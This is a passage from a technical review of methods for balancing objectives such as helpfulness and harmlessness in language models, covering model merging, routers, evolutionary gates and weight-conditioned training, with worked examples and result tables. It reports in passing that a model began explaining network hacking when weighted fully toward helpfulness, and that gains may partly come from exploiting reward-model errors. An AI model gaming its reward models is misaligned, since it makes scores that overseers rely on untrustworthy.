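Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a full answer and a cautious one, and the starting model gives each 50%. The helpfulness expert gives the full answer 90%, and the harmlessness expert gives it 20%. With equal weights, the products are:

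- full answer: 0.9^0.5 × 0.2^0.5 ≈ 0.424
- cautious answer: 0.1^0.5 × 0.8^0.5 ≈ 0.283

Dividing each by their sum gives 60% and 40%. Training on the weighted reward would give the same result. If β = 1, the experts' probabilities imply that the full answer scores ln 9 ≈ 2.20 points higher on helpfulness and ln 4 ≈ 1.39 points lower on harmlessness. With equal weights, it scores 0.405 points higher overall, and e^0.405 ≈ 1.5, the ratio of 60 to 40.

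A real model can produce far too many responses to compute a product for each one, so MOD works one token at a time. It raises each expert's probability for the next token to the power of that expert's weight, multiplies the results, and picks the token with the highest product. This is approximate, because the best choice of token also depends on what can follow it.

For example, suppose both experts give the opening "Sure" a probability of 0.52 and "First" 0.48. After "Sure", the helpfulness expert gives two possible continuations probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the harmlessness expert gives them 0.1 and 0.9. With equal weights, each complete response then has a product of 0.52 × 0.3 = 0.156. After "First", both experts give 0.9 to the same continuation, for a product of 0.48 × 0.9 = 0.432. The best complete response starts with "First", but MOD picks "Sure" because it chooses the opening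 without accounting for the experts' later disagreement. Shi and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that slower methods, which score whole responses, could reduce the problem.

The derivation also assumes perfect experts. For imperfect ones, Shi and colleagues prove that the loss is at most proportional to the largest error in any expert's log-probabilities. Keeping that error small could be difficult in practice, since an expert may be badly wrong about responses it almost never gives.

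In experiments with 7-billion-parameter models, MOD generally produced a better Pareto front than parameter averaging on summaries, chat and safety. Compared with policies trained for each weighting, it was generally ahead on summaries, behind when balancing harmlessness against humour, and slightly behind MODPO on safety. The paper reports that MOD achieved a 12.8% higher overall reward than parameter averaging when three objectives were weighted equally, but this percentage is hard to interpret because only differences between reward scores are meaningful.

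MOD can also combine models of different sizes, provided they share a tokenizer (the scheme that splits text into tokens). Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained for safety and the other for general quality. With weights of 0.75, 0.1 and 0.15, the combination scored 45% on a coding test, compared with 42% for the coding model. On maths problems it scored 44%, compared with 33% for the coding model and 49.5% for the general-quality model. The three models had different kinds of training, so the derivation doesn't strictly cover this case.

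### Why averages sag in the middle

Parameter averaging has no comparable derivation. Shi and colleagues prove that under a KL penalty there are cases in which no average of the experts' parameters gives the best policy. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, illustrate the problem with two invented rewards for a model that has only two parameters, x and y:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

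r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The best point for r₁ is (1, 1) and the best for r₂ is (3, −1). With equal weights on the two rewards, averaging these points gives (2, 0), but the optimum is (2, −0.6). The rewards are equally sensitive to x, so the best x is halfway between the two experts, but r₂ is four times as sensitive to y, so the best y is much closer to the second expert's value. Averaging the experts with a single pair of coefficients therefore can't reach the optimum.

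The weighted reward is −3.5 at the average and −2.6 at the optimum. Better coefficients recover most of the difference. Putting about 71% of the weight on the second expert raises the reward to −2.86, which is the highest that any average of these experts can reach and still 0.26 below the optimum.

The average in this example still satisfies linear mode connectivity. It scores −2 on r₁ and −5 on r₂, while the midpoints of the experts' scores are −4 and −10. But the point (1.54, −0.19) is better on both objectives, with scores of about −1.71 and −4.76. A front can therefore lie well above the straight line between the experts and still fall short of what is achievable. A test of linear mode connectivity won't detect this shortfall, because it compares the front with the straight line.

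The ends of the front don't have this problem, because each end is an expert trained for exactly that weighting. Conflict between the objectives probably makes the sag worse, because Rame and colleagues expect antagonistic rewards to push the experts further apart, and the bowl-shaped approximation becomes less reliable as the distance grows.

### Experts trained at mixed weightings

Bone Soups moves the experts towards the middle of the front. Each expert trains on a weighted sum of the objectives, with weight b on its main objective and the rest split evenly among the others. (The paper calls this weight β, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty.) With two objectives and b = 0.7, the experts train with weights (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). The method still takes one training run per objective.

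The user's weighting no longer works as a set of coefficients, since a user at (1, 0) would just get the (0.7, 0.3) expert. Bone Soups instead looks for coefficients that mix the experts' training weightings into the target:

λ₁ (0.7, 0.3) + λ₂ (0.3, 0.7) = (w₁, w₂),

which gives λ₁ = (w₁ − 0.3)/0.4 and λ₂ = 1 − λ₁. For a target of (0.6, 0.4), the coefficients are 0.75 and 0.25, and 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 is indeed 0.6. For (0.9, 0.1), they are 1.5 and −0.5. The merged parameters are then θ₁ + 0.5(θ₁ − θ₂), which means starting at the first expert and moving directly away from the second by half the distance between them.

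This is extrapolation rather than averaging. With b = 0.7, six of the eleven weightings on the usual grid need a negative coefficient. Xie and colleagues keep the negative coefficients and argue that they can improve performance in regions that averaging can't reach.

The two invented rewards illustrate the method's benefits and risks. The table shows how far each approach falls short of the best achievable weighted reward, first for averages of the single-objective experts and then for Bone Soups with b = 0.7.

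| Target weighting | Single-objective experts | Bone Soups, b = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.73 |

The sag almost disappears between the mixed experts. Extrapolation is still slightly better than averaging at (0.9, 0.1), but at (1, 0) it is much worse than using the expert for r₁.

Language models may lose less at the ends of the front, because single-objective training has its own problems. When Xie and colleagues trained an expert only on factuality, it moved away from the starting model so quickly that it hit the KL limit and training stopped early. An expert trained on a mixture of objectives became more factual, although factuality counted for less in its reward. In their question-answering experiments, the extrapolated models at the ends of the front outscored the single-objective experts.

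The paper adds another step that does not depend on the user's weighting. It moves the merged model further from the starting model, by 10% to 50% of the distance already covered. The researchers chose the percentage using validation data. The extra step improved the front for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The next table shows the hypervolumes that Xie and colleagues measured with LLaMA-2 7B.

| Objectives | Rewarded Soups | MOD | Bone Soups |
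|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.24 |
| Helpfulness and humour | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.24 |
| Faithfulness and summary preference | 0.61 | 0.62 | 1.12 |

MOD scored almost the same as parameter averaging on this measure, so its better theory made little difference here. Bone Soups clearly beat both. On summaries, a conditioned model, Rewards-in-Context, had an even larger hypervolume (1.23), but only six of its eleven results were on its own Pareto front.

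Two further experiments on question answering help explain the gains. In the first, Xie and colleagues tried eleven sets of mixed training weightings, eight of them chosen at random, and all eleven ranked above Rewarded Soups on each of three pairs of objectives. Training on mixtures therefore seems to matter more than the exact mixture. In the second, they took the user's weighting as the coefficients instead of solving for them. Most of the advantage disappeared, and on factuality and completeness the results fell below Rewarded Soups.

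Xie and colleagues conclude that the choice of b has little effect on performance, but they base this on experiments with question answering and summarisation, not the assistant task. When Lee and colleagues varied b on the assistant task in 2026, the front collapsed at some values, especially at 0.6. The original selection procedure, a short trial run at each setting, had picked 0.6 for all three question-answering pairs.

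Setting b to 0.6 is risky, probably because it requires large coefficients. To serve a user at (1, 0), the coefficients are 1.33 and −0.33 with b = 0.8, 1.75 and −0.75 with b = 0.7, and 3 and −2 with b = 0.6. As b approaches 0.5, the experts become nearly identical, so covering the full range means magnifying small differences between them, some of which are just noise from training. In an extreme case, Shi and colleagues merged parameters with coefficients of 5 and −4, and the model repeated a single word. MOD still produced coherent sentences with the same numbers as weights.

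Bone Soups still had a larger hypervolume than Rewarded Soups on all three pairs of objectives in Lee and colleagues' replication. They used b = 0.7 and left out the extra move away from the starting model, because the released code tuned that move on validation data that overlapped with the training data. Mixed experts are an improvement, but a developer has to check b on the task at hand.

### Alternating training and merging

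Another way to keep experts from drifting apart is to merge them before they have gone far. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MapReduce LoRA*, do this repeatedly:

1. Train one adapter for each reward, in parallel and for a limited number of steps, from a shared base model.
2. Average the adapters and add the result to the base model.
3. Start again from the new base.

Rewarded Soups follows the same procedure as MapReduce LoRA but stops after one long round. In MapReduce LoRA's later rounds, every expert starts from a model that already reflects all the rewards.

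The paper models each round as a trade-off between improving a reward f_i and staying near the current base θ_k:

θ_i = the θ that maximises f_i(θ) − ‖θ − θ_k‖²/(2η).

The new base is the mean of these θ_i. A larger η lets the experts move further in each round. Chen and colleagues argue that, under certain smoothness conditions, the gap to the best policy for equal weights shrinks by a constant factor every round.

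This argument is a little too strong. The process stops where the experts' steps cancel out, which isn't quite where the mean reward is highest. With the two invented rewards from Bone Soups and η = 0.1, it settles at y ≈ −0.45 instead of the optimal −0.6. The mean reward there is still only 0.05 below its maximum, compared with 0.90 below for averaging once. Reducing η to 0.01 brings y to about −0.58, but each round makes less progress.

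Most of the experiments were on images and video. Chen and colleagues used four rounds for images and scored the results on GenEval (whether a picture matches the objects in the prompt), PickScore (a prediction of human preference) and the accuracy of text inside the picture. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium improved by 36.1%, 4.6% and 55.7% on these measures, and FLUX.1-dev by 32.7%, 4.3% and 67.1%. Stable Diffusion's GenEval score rose from 0.68 to about 0.93, level with an expert trained on GenEval alone. Its PickScore rose from 21.8 to about 22.8, below the 23.4 of an expert trained on PickScore alone. Three rounds on the video model HunyuanVideo improved visual quality by 48.1% and motion quality by 90.0%.

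These image rewards hardly conflict, however. Training Stable Diffusion on PickScore alone also raised its GenEval score from 0.68 to 0.76 and its text accuracy from 0.60 to 0.72. Experts that already raise each other's scores are easy to merge, so the results are weak evidence of how well merging works when objectives conflict.

The language experiment is more relevant. It used LLaMA-2 7B on the assistant task from Bone Soups, with three rounds of merging. Chen and colleagues report improvements of 43.4% in helpfulness and 136.7% in harmlessness. The size of these percentages again means little, but both objectives improved together.

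Repeated merging gives up some of the convenience of separate experts. All the training runs have to finish a round before the next can start, and each merge builds a particular balance of objectives into the base model. A developer also can't add an objective later just by training another expert from the original model, which is how Jang and colleagues added new styles, because the existing experts no longer start from that model.

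## Experts spread along the front

Averages of single-objective experts fall short mainly in the middle of the front, so Li and colleagues add experts there in HoE (hierarchical mixture of experts). HoE compresses existing single-objective models into adapters, merges these models into further adapters for the weightings in between, and trains only small routers. A final step without parameters picks the experts for each user.

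### From full models to adapters

HoE starts with one finished model for each objective, which a developer can sometimes download. Subtracting the parameters of the shared starting model leaves the change that training made:

τ_i = θ_i − θ_ref.

This difference is as large as the model itself. To shrink it, HoE uses truncated singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of simple matrices:

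τ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank 1. The singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on run from largest to smallest and measure how much each term contributes. Keeping the first r terms gives the closest matrix of rank r, which has the form of a LoRA adapter. The columns σ_k u_k make up B, and the rows v_kᵀ make up A. For example, if the singular values are 10, 6, 1 and 1, their squares sum to 138, and the first two terms account for 136 of that, or about 99%.

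A small error in the matrix can still cause a large change in behaviour. In their preprint, Li and colleagues found that plain SVD noticeably reduced accuracy, so they used a version that accounts for the inputs each layer typically receives. To make a maths adapter, they subtracted the Llama 2 7B chat model from a maths model, set the smallest 40% of the differences to zero and kept the top 128 terms. They multiplied the result by 1.9, a factor they chose by looking at test results. Adding the adapter raised the chat model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from about 26% to about 68%.

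For a weighting in between, HoE merges the full-size differences and compresses the result in the same way. It merges them using PCB-Merging instead of a plain weighted sum. PCB-Merging strengthens parameter changes that help every objective and weakens ones that conflict. The table shows a test with three models trained for Chinese, maths and code.

| Method | Chinese | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
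| Plain weighted sum | 35.4 | 48.7 | 9.8 |
| PCB-Merging at full size | 36.5 | 54.3 | 16.5 |
| Compressed adapter in HoE | 35.7 | 50.4 | 13.7 |

Compression loses much of the gain from the better merging. Li and colleagues say that merging improves performance by 40%, which matches the rise in the coding score from 9.8 to 13.7. The other two scores rose by less than 4%.

The adapter for (0.5, 0.5) is an expert in a weaker sense than a policy trained for that weighting, because it comes from merging models for the two ends of the front, without any training at (0.5, 0.5) itself.

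### Routers for single weightings

Adapters take up a lot of space, so HoE fills the gaps between them with routers. Each router belongs to one weighting and consists of a linear layer in every transformer block (the repeated unit of a language model). The layer takes the block's hidden state, the list of numbers representing the text at that point, and outputs a score for each nearby adapter. The mixture of adapters can therefore change between layers and from one word to the next, whereas Rewarded Soups uses the same coefficients throughout.

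In one example, a user wants helpfulness, harmlessness and humour roughly equally, and asks what to tell a friend whose heavy makeup makes her look like a clown. The model suggests saying "I think you look beautiful without makeup." The helpfulness adapter most influences the opening words, while the harmlessness and humour adapters more strongly influence the compliment.

The adapters stay frozen while reinforcement learning trains the router at its own weighting w. The training uses a smoothed form of Tchebycheff scalarisation. It keeps a second set of weights, v, and shifts them towards the objective with the largest weighted shortfall from its target z:

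log v_i ← log v_i + α w_i (z_i − J_i).

The algorithm then rescales the weights in v to sum to 1. Suppose the user's weights are equal, helpfulness is one point below its target, harmlessness is three points below, and α = 0.1. If the weights in v start equal, one update raises the weight on harmlessness to about 0.525. If the shortfalls stay the same, ten updates raise it to about 0.73. In Li and colleagues' comparison, training on a plain weighted sum often pushed policies towards the ends of the front and was often unstable. Training with Tchebycheff scalarisation was stable and still covered the whole front.

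### Picking the nearest experts

When a user supplies a weighting, HoE picks the closest experts from among its adapters and routers, using as many experts as there are objectives. It then writes the user's weighting as a weighted average of the experts' weightings, and each expert's share in that average determines how much it contributes.

Suppose there are two objectives and three experts, with weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 on the first objective. For a user who wants a weight of 0.3, the two closest experts are those at 0.5 and 0. Since 0.3 = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0, the user gets a mix of 60% the expert at 0.5 and 40% the expert at 0.

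Experts are spread along the front because it is a curve, and short straight lines between neighbouring experts follow it better than one long line between its ends. Li and colleagues report that mixtures of neighbouring experts did not fall below the straight line between those experts.

However, the two closest experts don't always lie on either side of the user. With experts at 0, 0.5, 0.6 and 1 and a user at 0.7, the closest two are at 0.6 and 0.5. Both are below 0.7, so no weighted average of them can reach it. The only solution has coefficients of 2 and −1, which is extrapolation, as in Bone Soups. The published version of HoE requires coefficients that are non-negative and sum to 1, and it gives no rule for this case. The problem doesn't arise in its own example, where the user is at 0.6 and the experts are at 0.5 and 0.7.

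The problem also arises in the paper's experiments. For helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, HoE had adapters at the three corners and at (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), plus a router at (0.25, 0.25, 0.5). One of the tested weightings was (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The two closest experts are the adapter at (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) and then the router, and both put too much weight on humour. The helpfulness and harmlessness adapters tie for third, and adding only one would make the first two weights unequal, so no average of the three nearest experts gives the right weighting.

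The software may handle this differently from the written rule. In the paper's overview diagram, a user at (5/9, 3/9, 1/9) gets shares of 2/9, 4/9 and 1/3. These shares match the experts at (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which surround the user, even though the expert at (½, 0, ½) is closer than the one at (1, 0, 0). Choosing experts that surround the user would solve the problem. The user at 0.7 would then get 75% of the expert at 0.6 and 25% of the expert at 1.

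### Results

The preprint lists 14 objectives, 200 tested weightings and 15 rival methods. Li and colleagues raise the number of objectives to 16 in the version published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. HoE used few experts. In the setups with two, three and five objectives, it had one adapter for each objective, plus one adapter and one router to cover the space between these single-objective experts.

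Li and colleagues tested seven pairs of objectives, and HoE's front dominated those of Rewarded Soups and MOD on all of them. HoE also did better than Rewards-in-Context, a conditioned model, on five pairs. On one pair of summarisation rewards, it led by about 2 points on one reward and 0.8 on the other. On helpfulness and harmlessness, Rewards-in-Context was slightly better at a few weightings. The researchers suggest that Rewards-in-Context's online training helps when objectives conflict strongly. They also say that HoE approaches the upper bound set by MORLHF, but they trained MORLHF policies at only a few weightings because of the compute required.

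The three-objective tests used Llama 3.1 8B and two datasets that none of the methods had trained on. HoE came first in 11 of 14 comparisons. Two of the three exceptions were for helpfulness and harmlessness together. On the HelpSteer2 dataset, HoE scored 2.36 on helpfulness alone and 1.50 on harmlessness alone, well above every rival. It scored only 0.66 on the pair, while the seven rivals scored between 0.70 and 0.95 and the starting model scored 0.63. The paper says that one rival, PAD, was slightly ahead in the three exceptions, which understates how far HoE fell behind on this pair. An extra expert in the middle ought to help most with this pair, because these objectives conflict most.

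The largest test used the five objectives of the HelpSteer dataset: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The paper reports an unweighted average of the five scores even when the user's weights are unequal. The averages in the table use the user's weights, first with all five equal, then with complexity and verbosity at one third each and the other three at one ninth each. The last two columns show how much the complexity and verbosity scores rose when their weights increased.

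| Method | Equal weights | More weight on complexity and verbosity | Rise in complexity | Rise in verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 58.2 | 51.6 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| MOD | 60.0 | 53.8 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 61.1 | 54.0 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| HoE | 62.1 | 55.1 | 0.4 | 1.8 |

HoE has the highest weighted score in both cases, but it responds least to the change in weighting. Its advantage here comes more from scoring well on every objective than from following the user's preferences closely.

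### How many experts are enough

Li and colleagues also varied the number of experts, starting with two single-objective adapters for two objectives. Adding one router helped modestly. Adding one merged adapter instead helped much more near its own weighting, but performance dropped quickly at other weightings. Adding both the router and the merged adapter gave a nearly complete front. Replacing the router with a second merged adapter came close to MORLHF, although the second merged adapter improved the front by less than the first.

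The results for three objectives, on prompts from the Personalized Soups experiments, follow the same pattern. The fourth adapter in the table is the merged adapter for equal weights.

| Experts | Helpful and harmless | Harmless and humorous | Humorous and helpful | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 adapters, 1 router | 0.97 | 1.58 | 1.53 | 1.03 |
| 3 adapters, several routers | 0.99 | 1.62 | 1.65 | 1.03 |
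| 4 adapters, no router | 1.01 | 1.70 | 1.69 | 1.06 |
| 4 adapters, 1 router | 1.02 | 1.79 | 1.78 | 1.03 |
| 4 adapters, 3 routers | 1.05 | 1.86 | 1.91 | 1.15 |

One merged adapter helps more than several routers, and adding routers usually improves the results further. Neither helps much with the helpful and harmless pair, where PAD scored 1.25. With five objectives, going from one router to five raised the average scores by 0.2 to 0.8 points, but the merged adapter also changed between those runs.

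Higher adapter ranks gave better results. Maths was the most sensitive, with clear losses below rank 128, while the assistant tasks were stable at 128. The published version recommends a rank of 256 as a compromise between quality and size.

### Does HoE show that separate experts are better?

The main argument for HoE is that a model shared across weightings performs worse than each expert at that expert's own weighting. In the preprint, Li and colleagues support this with citations and an explanatory figure that shows the shared model's front below the experts' fronts. The ICLR version keeps both but adds no direct test. Such a test would train one conditioned model and several per-weighting policies with the same algorithm, data and number of trainable parameters, then compare them at each policy's weighting.

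The comparison with Rewards-in-Context is the closest substitute, but the two methods also use different training algorithms. Its results don't fit the argument especially well either. If interference between weightings were the main problem, a conditioned model should do worst when the objectives conflict, yet Rewards-in-Context held up best on helpfulness and harmlessness.

HoE's experts also differ from those in the argument, because the middle adapter is a merge rather than an expert trained exclusively for one weighting. The results better support a narrower conclusion, that adding a merged adapter and a router to single-objective experts usually beats plain averaging.

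A separate experiment compared HoE with LoRAMoE on four tasks. LoRAMoE trains several adapters and one router together, with equal weight on every task. It did well on summaries and maths but poorly on two assistant tasks that required telling harmful requests from ones that only look harmful. HoE did better on these two, which Li and colleagues attribute to its use of a router trained only for that pair. But LoRAMoE doesn't take a weighting as an input, so the experiment shows that a specialist can beat a fixed compromise but doesn't test one against a conditioned model.

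The researchers acknowledge two limitations. HoE depends on single-objective models that may not exist and can be slow and impractical to train from scratch. It also depends on merging and compression, which worked for the objectives they tested but may fail for others. Their description of HoE as largely "training-free" applies only when the single-objective models already exist.

### Evolving a set of routers

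In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) keep one adapter for each objective and spread only the routers, which they call gates, along the front. They argue that fixed merging coefficients are a poor compromise because the best mixture depends on the prompt. Almost any answer to a safe question will be harmless, so the model can use more of the helpfulness adapter. A dangerous request needs more of the harmlessness adapter, even if the user's weighting is the same.

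Trying many mixtures on each prompt and choosing the best one raised the weighted score by up to 13.1% on a safety task, 19.3% on an assistant task and 24.7% on summaries, compared with using the user's weighting as fixed coefficients. These gains are an estimate of how much fixing the coefficients lowers the score.

These figures probably overstate the problem, because the highest of many scores partly reflects luck. If ten mixtures gave equally good responses on average, with independent and normally distributed scores, the best of the ten scores would still be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on average. On summaries, the gain was 19% at one weighting that put everything on a single objective, where the fixed mixture is just the expert trained for that objective.

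A gate is a small network with about a million parameters. At each layer, it takes the hidden state and outputs coefficients for the adapters, which can be exactly 0 or 1. It doesn't receive the user's weighting. The developer instead stores a set of gates with different balances and gives each user the one with the best score for their weighting, much as C-MORL picks from its stored policies. The gates come from an evolutionary algorithm:

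1. Create 20 random gates for two objectives, or 40 for three.
2. Make new gates by combining the parameters of two existing ones and adding random noise.
3. Score all the gates on a new batch of 1,024 prompts, keeping a separate average for each objective.
4. Discard any gate that another one dominates.
5. Fill the next generation one gate at a time, always adding the gate that increases the hypervolume most.
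6. Repeat for 30 to 105 generations, depending on the task.

This restores MOEA/D's step of combining two solutions, which is practical here because only the gates change. It also needs no scalarisation during training, so it can keep gates on parts of the front that bend inwards.

The selection in step 5 can reduce the hypervolume on a given batch, although Kong and colleagues claim it never does. Suppose the population has room for two gates and holds two that score (10, 4) and (4, 10). Measured from (0, 0), their hypervolume is 40 + 40 − 16 = 64. A new gate that scores (7, 7) covers 49 by itself, more than either of the others, so the algorithm picks it first. Adding either of the old gates then contributes only 12, for a total of 61. Such losses are probably small with 20 or 40 gates.

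The next table gives average weighted scores with Llama 2 7B, after rescaling each objective to run from 0 to 1.

| Method | Safety | Summaries | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 0.750 | 0.665 | 0.701 |
| MOD | 0.751 | 0.670 | 0.700 |
| HoE | 0.743 | 0.640 | 0.690 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.491 | 0.585 | 0.671 |
| MORLHF | 0.709 | 0.659 | 0.746 |
| Evolutionary Soups | 0.776 | 0.730 | 0.732 |

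Evolutionary Soups did best on the first two tasks and came second to MORLHF on the third. It also had the smallest average Tchebycheff shortfall on all three. HoE scored below Rewarded Soups on every task. This contradicts the HoE paper, but HoE had only one run, while Rewarded Soups and Evolutionary Soups each had three.

MORLHF is an unreliable upper bound here. With all the weight on safety, its policy scored 0.65, while the safety expert in Rewarded Soups scored 0.96. Both were trained on the safety reward alone, so the MORLHF training run must have gone badly.

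Part of the advantage of Evolutionary Soups comes from choosing the best stored gate for each weighting, whereas the other methods had to use the model or mixture that belonged to that weighting. A developer using Rewarded Soups could also try several mixtures and keep the best, as Rame and colleagues suggest. However, Evolutionary Soups also produced a larger front than HoE on the safety task, with a hypervolume of 0.81 compared with 0.60, and hypervolume doesn't depend on which user gets which model.

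The researchers also tested parts of the method separately on the safety task. Using one set of coefficients for all layers reduced the hypervolume from 0.81 to 0.65 with Llama 2 7B, but only from 0.89 to 0.87 with Qwen2 7B. Gates that vary by layer may therefore matter much more for some models than others. Replacing step 5 with an older rule, which favours gates whose scores are far apart, reduced the hypervolume only slightly for both models.

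A third variant was meant to isolate the effect of evolution by training the gates with gradients instead. Its results are those of HoE, which also differs from Evolutionary Soups in other ways. Kong and colleagues attribute its lower scores to gradient training, which they say optimises a weighted sum and can't reach the parts of the front that bend inwards. But Li and colleagues report training HoE's routers with Tchebycheff scalarisation, so this explanation doesn't fit the method they describe.

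The responses suggest that a gate can find a compromise between the experts instead of alternating between them. When asked how to hack a computer network, the model started to explain if all the weight was on helpfulness, and gave a one-line refusal if all the weight was on safety. With equal weights, it refused but suggested ways to learn about network security.

Kong and colleagues expect problems when there are many objectives, because a fixed number of gates covers a larger front more thinly. They also used the same reward models for training and evaluation, so some of the gains could come from exploiting errors in those models. On the safety task, they had another language model judge a sample of responses, and its ratings broadly agreed.

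Kong and colleagues attribute the remaining gap with MORLHF on the assistant task to the frozen adapters. However well a gate chooses the coefficients, it can only combine what the experts already contain, and the same is true of HoE's routers. They suggest that closing the gap will probably require more than merging, such as training the experts and gates together.

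## One model trained across all weightings

When a developer merges experts, they use a formula to produce the model for a user who chooses the weighting (0.5, 0.5), and never train it on that weighting. Lee and colleagues argue that developers should optimise the trade-offs directly, by training one model at (0.5, 0.5), (0.6, 0.4) and any other weighting a user might choose.

Liu and colleagues, who built C-MORL, rejected this approach for robots because a conditioned network has to cover too many weightings and situations. Lee and colleagues reply that a language model has an advantage because it can already adjust its behaviour to a preference stated in its prompt. For example, a chat model answers differently when a user asks it to be brief or careful.

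### The average objective

Training a conditioned model usually means maximising its average weighted score:

maximise over θ: E[J_w(π_θ)], with w drawn from p.

Here θ is the model's parameters, and J_w is the weighted score of the model's responses when it receives the weighting w. The sampling distribution p sets how often each weighting comes up in training. At each step, the developer draws a weighting, gives it to the model with a prompt, scores the response on every objective, and adjusts θ to raise the weighted sum.

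If one set of parameters could reach the best policy at every weighting, the choice of p would matter little, as long as p covered every region. If no single set can, p determines which users the model serves well. A change that gains 0.1 points at 90% of the sampled weightings and loses 0.5 at the other 10% still raises the average, so training will make it.

Most researchers draw weightings from a Dirichlet distribution, whose density is proportional to

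w₁^(α₁ − 1) · w₂^(α₂ − 1) · …

The numbers α₁, α₂ and so on are called concentrations. If they all equal 1, every weighting is equally likely. Values below 1 make weightings near the edges of the weighting space more likely, and values above 1 make those near the centre more likely. The table shows how often the first of two weights falls in the middle or near an end when both concentrations are equal.

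| Concentration | Between 0.4 and 0.6 | Below 0.1 or above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 41% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 47% | 0.2% |

### Target scores in the prompt

In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) use supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. They score every response in an existing dataset with each reward model, write the scores into the prompt, and fine-tune the model to reproduce the response. Bad responses are also useful, because the model learns from them what low-scoring responses look like. At run time, the developer writes high scores into the prompt and the model produces a response to match.

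Few responses in the dataset score highly on both helpfulness and harmlessness, so the model sees few examples of what users most want. Yang and colleagues therefore add further rounds of training. They ask the model for responses to 20,000 prompts, setting the target to the maximum on every objective except one, which gets a random target. They score the results and discard any response that falls below the 70th percentile on every objective. They then train the model on the remaining responses and on original data filtered the same way.

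Users supply weights, so the method also needs a rule for turning these into target scores. With N objectives, an objective whose weight is at least 1/N gets the highest score in the training data as its target. Below 1/N, the target falls in proportion to the weight. With weights of (0.8, 0.2), the target is the maximum for the first objective and 40% of the way up the range for the second. At (0.5, 0.5), both targets are at the maximum. A simpler rule makes every target proportional to its weight, which sets mediocre targets for both objectives at (0.5, 0.5). It gave worse results.

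With Llama 2 7B, Rewards-in-Context produced better fronts than Rewarded Soups and MORLHF on two pairs of assistant objectives and two pairs of summarisation objectives. Training it took about a tenth of the GPU time needed to train five MORLHF policies. Part of its lead on summarisation probably comes from starting with the base model, which scored well on faithfulness. The other two methods start from a fine-tuned version that had become less faithful.

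Rewards-in-Context imitates responses that have certain scores instead of maximising the average objective or any reward, so it can improve only as far as its own filtered samples allow.

### The weighting in the prompt

A more direct method is to write the weighting itself into the prompt and train on the weighted score. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, do this with a method called MO-ODPO. Each training step works as follows:

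1. Draw a weighting from a Dirichlet distribution and round it to one decimal place.
2. Put a line such as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2" before the prompt.
3. Generate two responses and compute the weighted score of each. The reward models see only the original prompt.
4. Label the higher-scoring response as preferred, and update the model with the ordinary DPO loss.

Suppose one response scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, and another scores 0.5 and 0.7. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, the weighted scores are 0.76 and 0.54, so the model learns to favour the first response. With the weights swapped, the scores are 0.34 and 0.66, and it learns to favour the second. Only the line with the weights differs between the two prompts, so the model has to use it to favour the right response. If one response is better on both objectives, it is preferred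 at every weighting, and the pair doesn't help the model learn to use the weights.

Gupta and colleagues tested MO-ODPO with two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model, on helpfulness and harmlessness and on two qualities of summaries. Its front dominated those of Rewarded Soups, Rewards-in-Context and a conditioned model trained with conventional reinforcement learning. It did not dominate a merge of two experts trained with online DPO, which had the widest front and the highest score on each single objective. The researchers still judge the merge's trade-offs to be worse, because each expert did poorly on the other's objective. The single model took two passes through the data and each expert took one, so the total training was about the same.

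In a separate test, another language model compared responses at the weightings (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). MO-ODPO's win rate was between 3% and 15% higher than those of the other methods. The closest was the other model with weights in its prompt, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from conditioning on the weights and only some from DPO.

Further training also affected Rewards-in-Context and MO-ODPO differently. On summaries, Rewards-in-Context had a wide front after one pass through the data but then stopped improving. MO-ODPO's front started narrow, at higher scores, and widened with further training. A short training run may therefore make a conditioned model look less steerable than it can become.

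### Tying the scores to the weighting

A weighted sum rewards high scores, but it doesn't require the balance of scores to match the balance of weights. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, add such a requirement in a method called MOC. It also puts the weighting in the prompt, and maximises

c₁ · J_w − c₂ · max(0, D − 0.1),

where D is the squared distance between the weights and the model's average scores after rescaling. The coefficients c₁ and c₂ sum to 1, and the algorithm recalculates them at every step. It looks for the combination of the two gradients that has the smallest length, because this gives a direction that improves both terms whenever one exists. Computing full gradients for both terms would be slow, so MOC uses an approximation based on how much better each response scored than expected.

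The rescaling subtracts the running average, divides by two standard deviations and adds 1. An average score becomes 1, and a score two standard deviations below average becomes 0. The penalty therefore pulls an objective with all the weight towards its average score, and an objective with no weight towards two standard deviations below its average. It can spread the scores out in the right order, but it does not reward the model for raising them.

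An experiment with Qwen2.5-7B supports this. Kendall's tau measures how closely the order of the results matches the order of the weights, where 1 is a perfect match and about 0 means no relation.

| Training objective | Hypervolume | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum and penalty | 10.9 | 0.96 |
| Weighted sum only | 6.3 | 0.56 |
| Penalty only | 1.9 | 0.02 |

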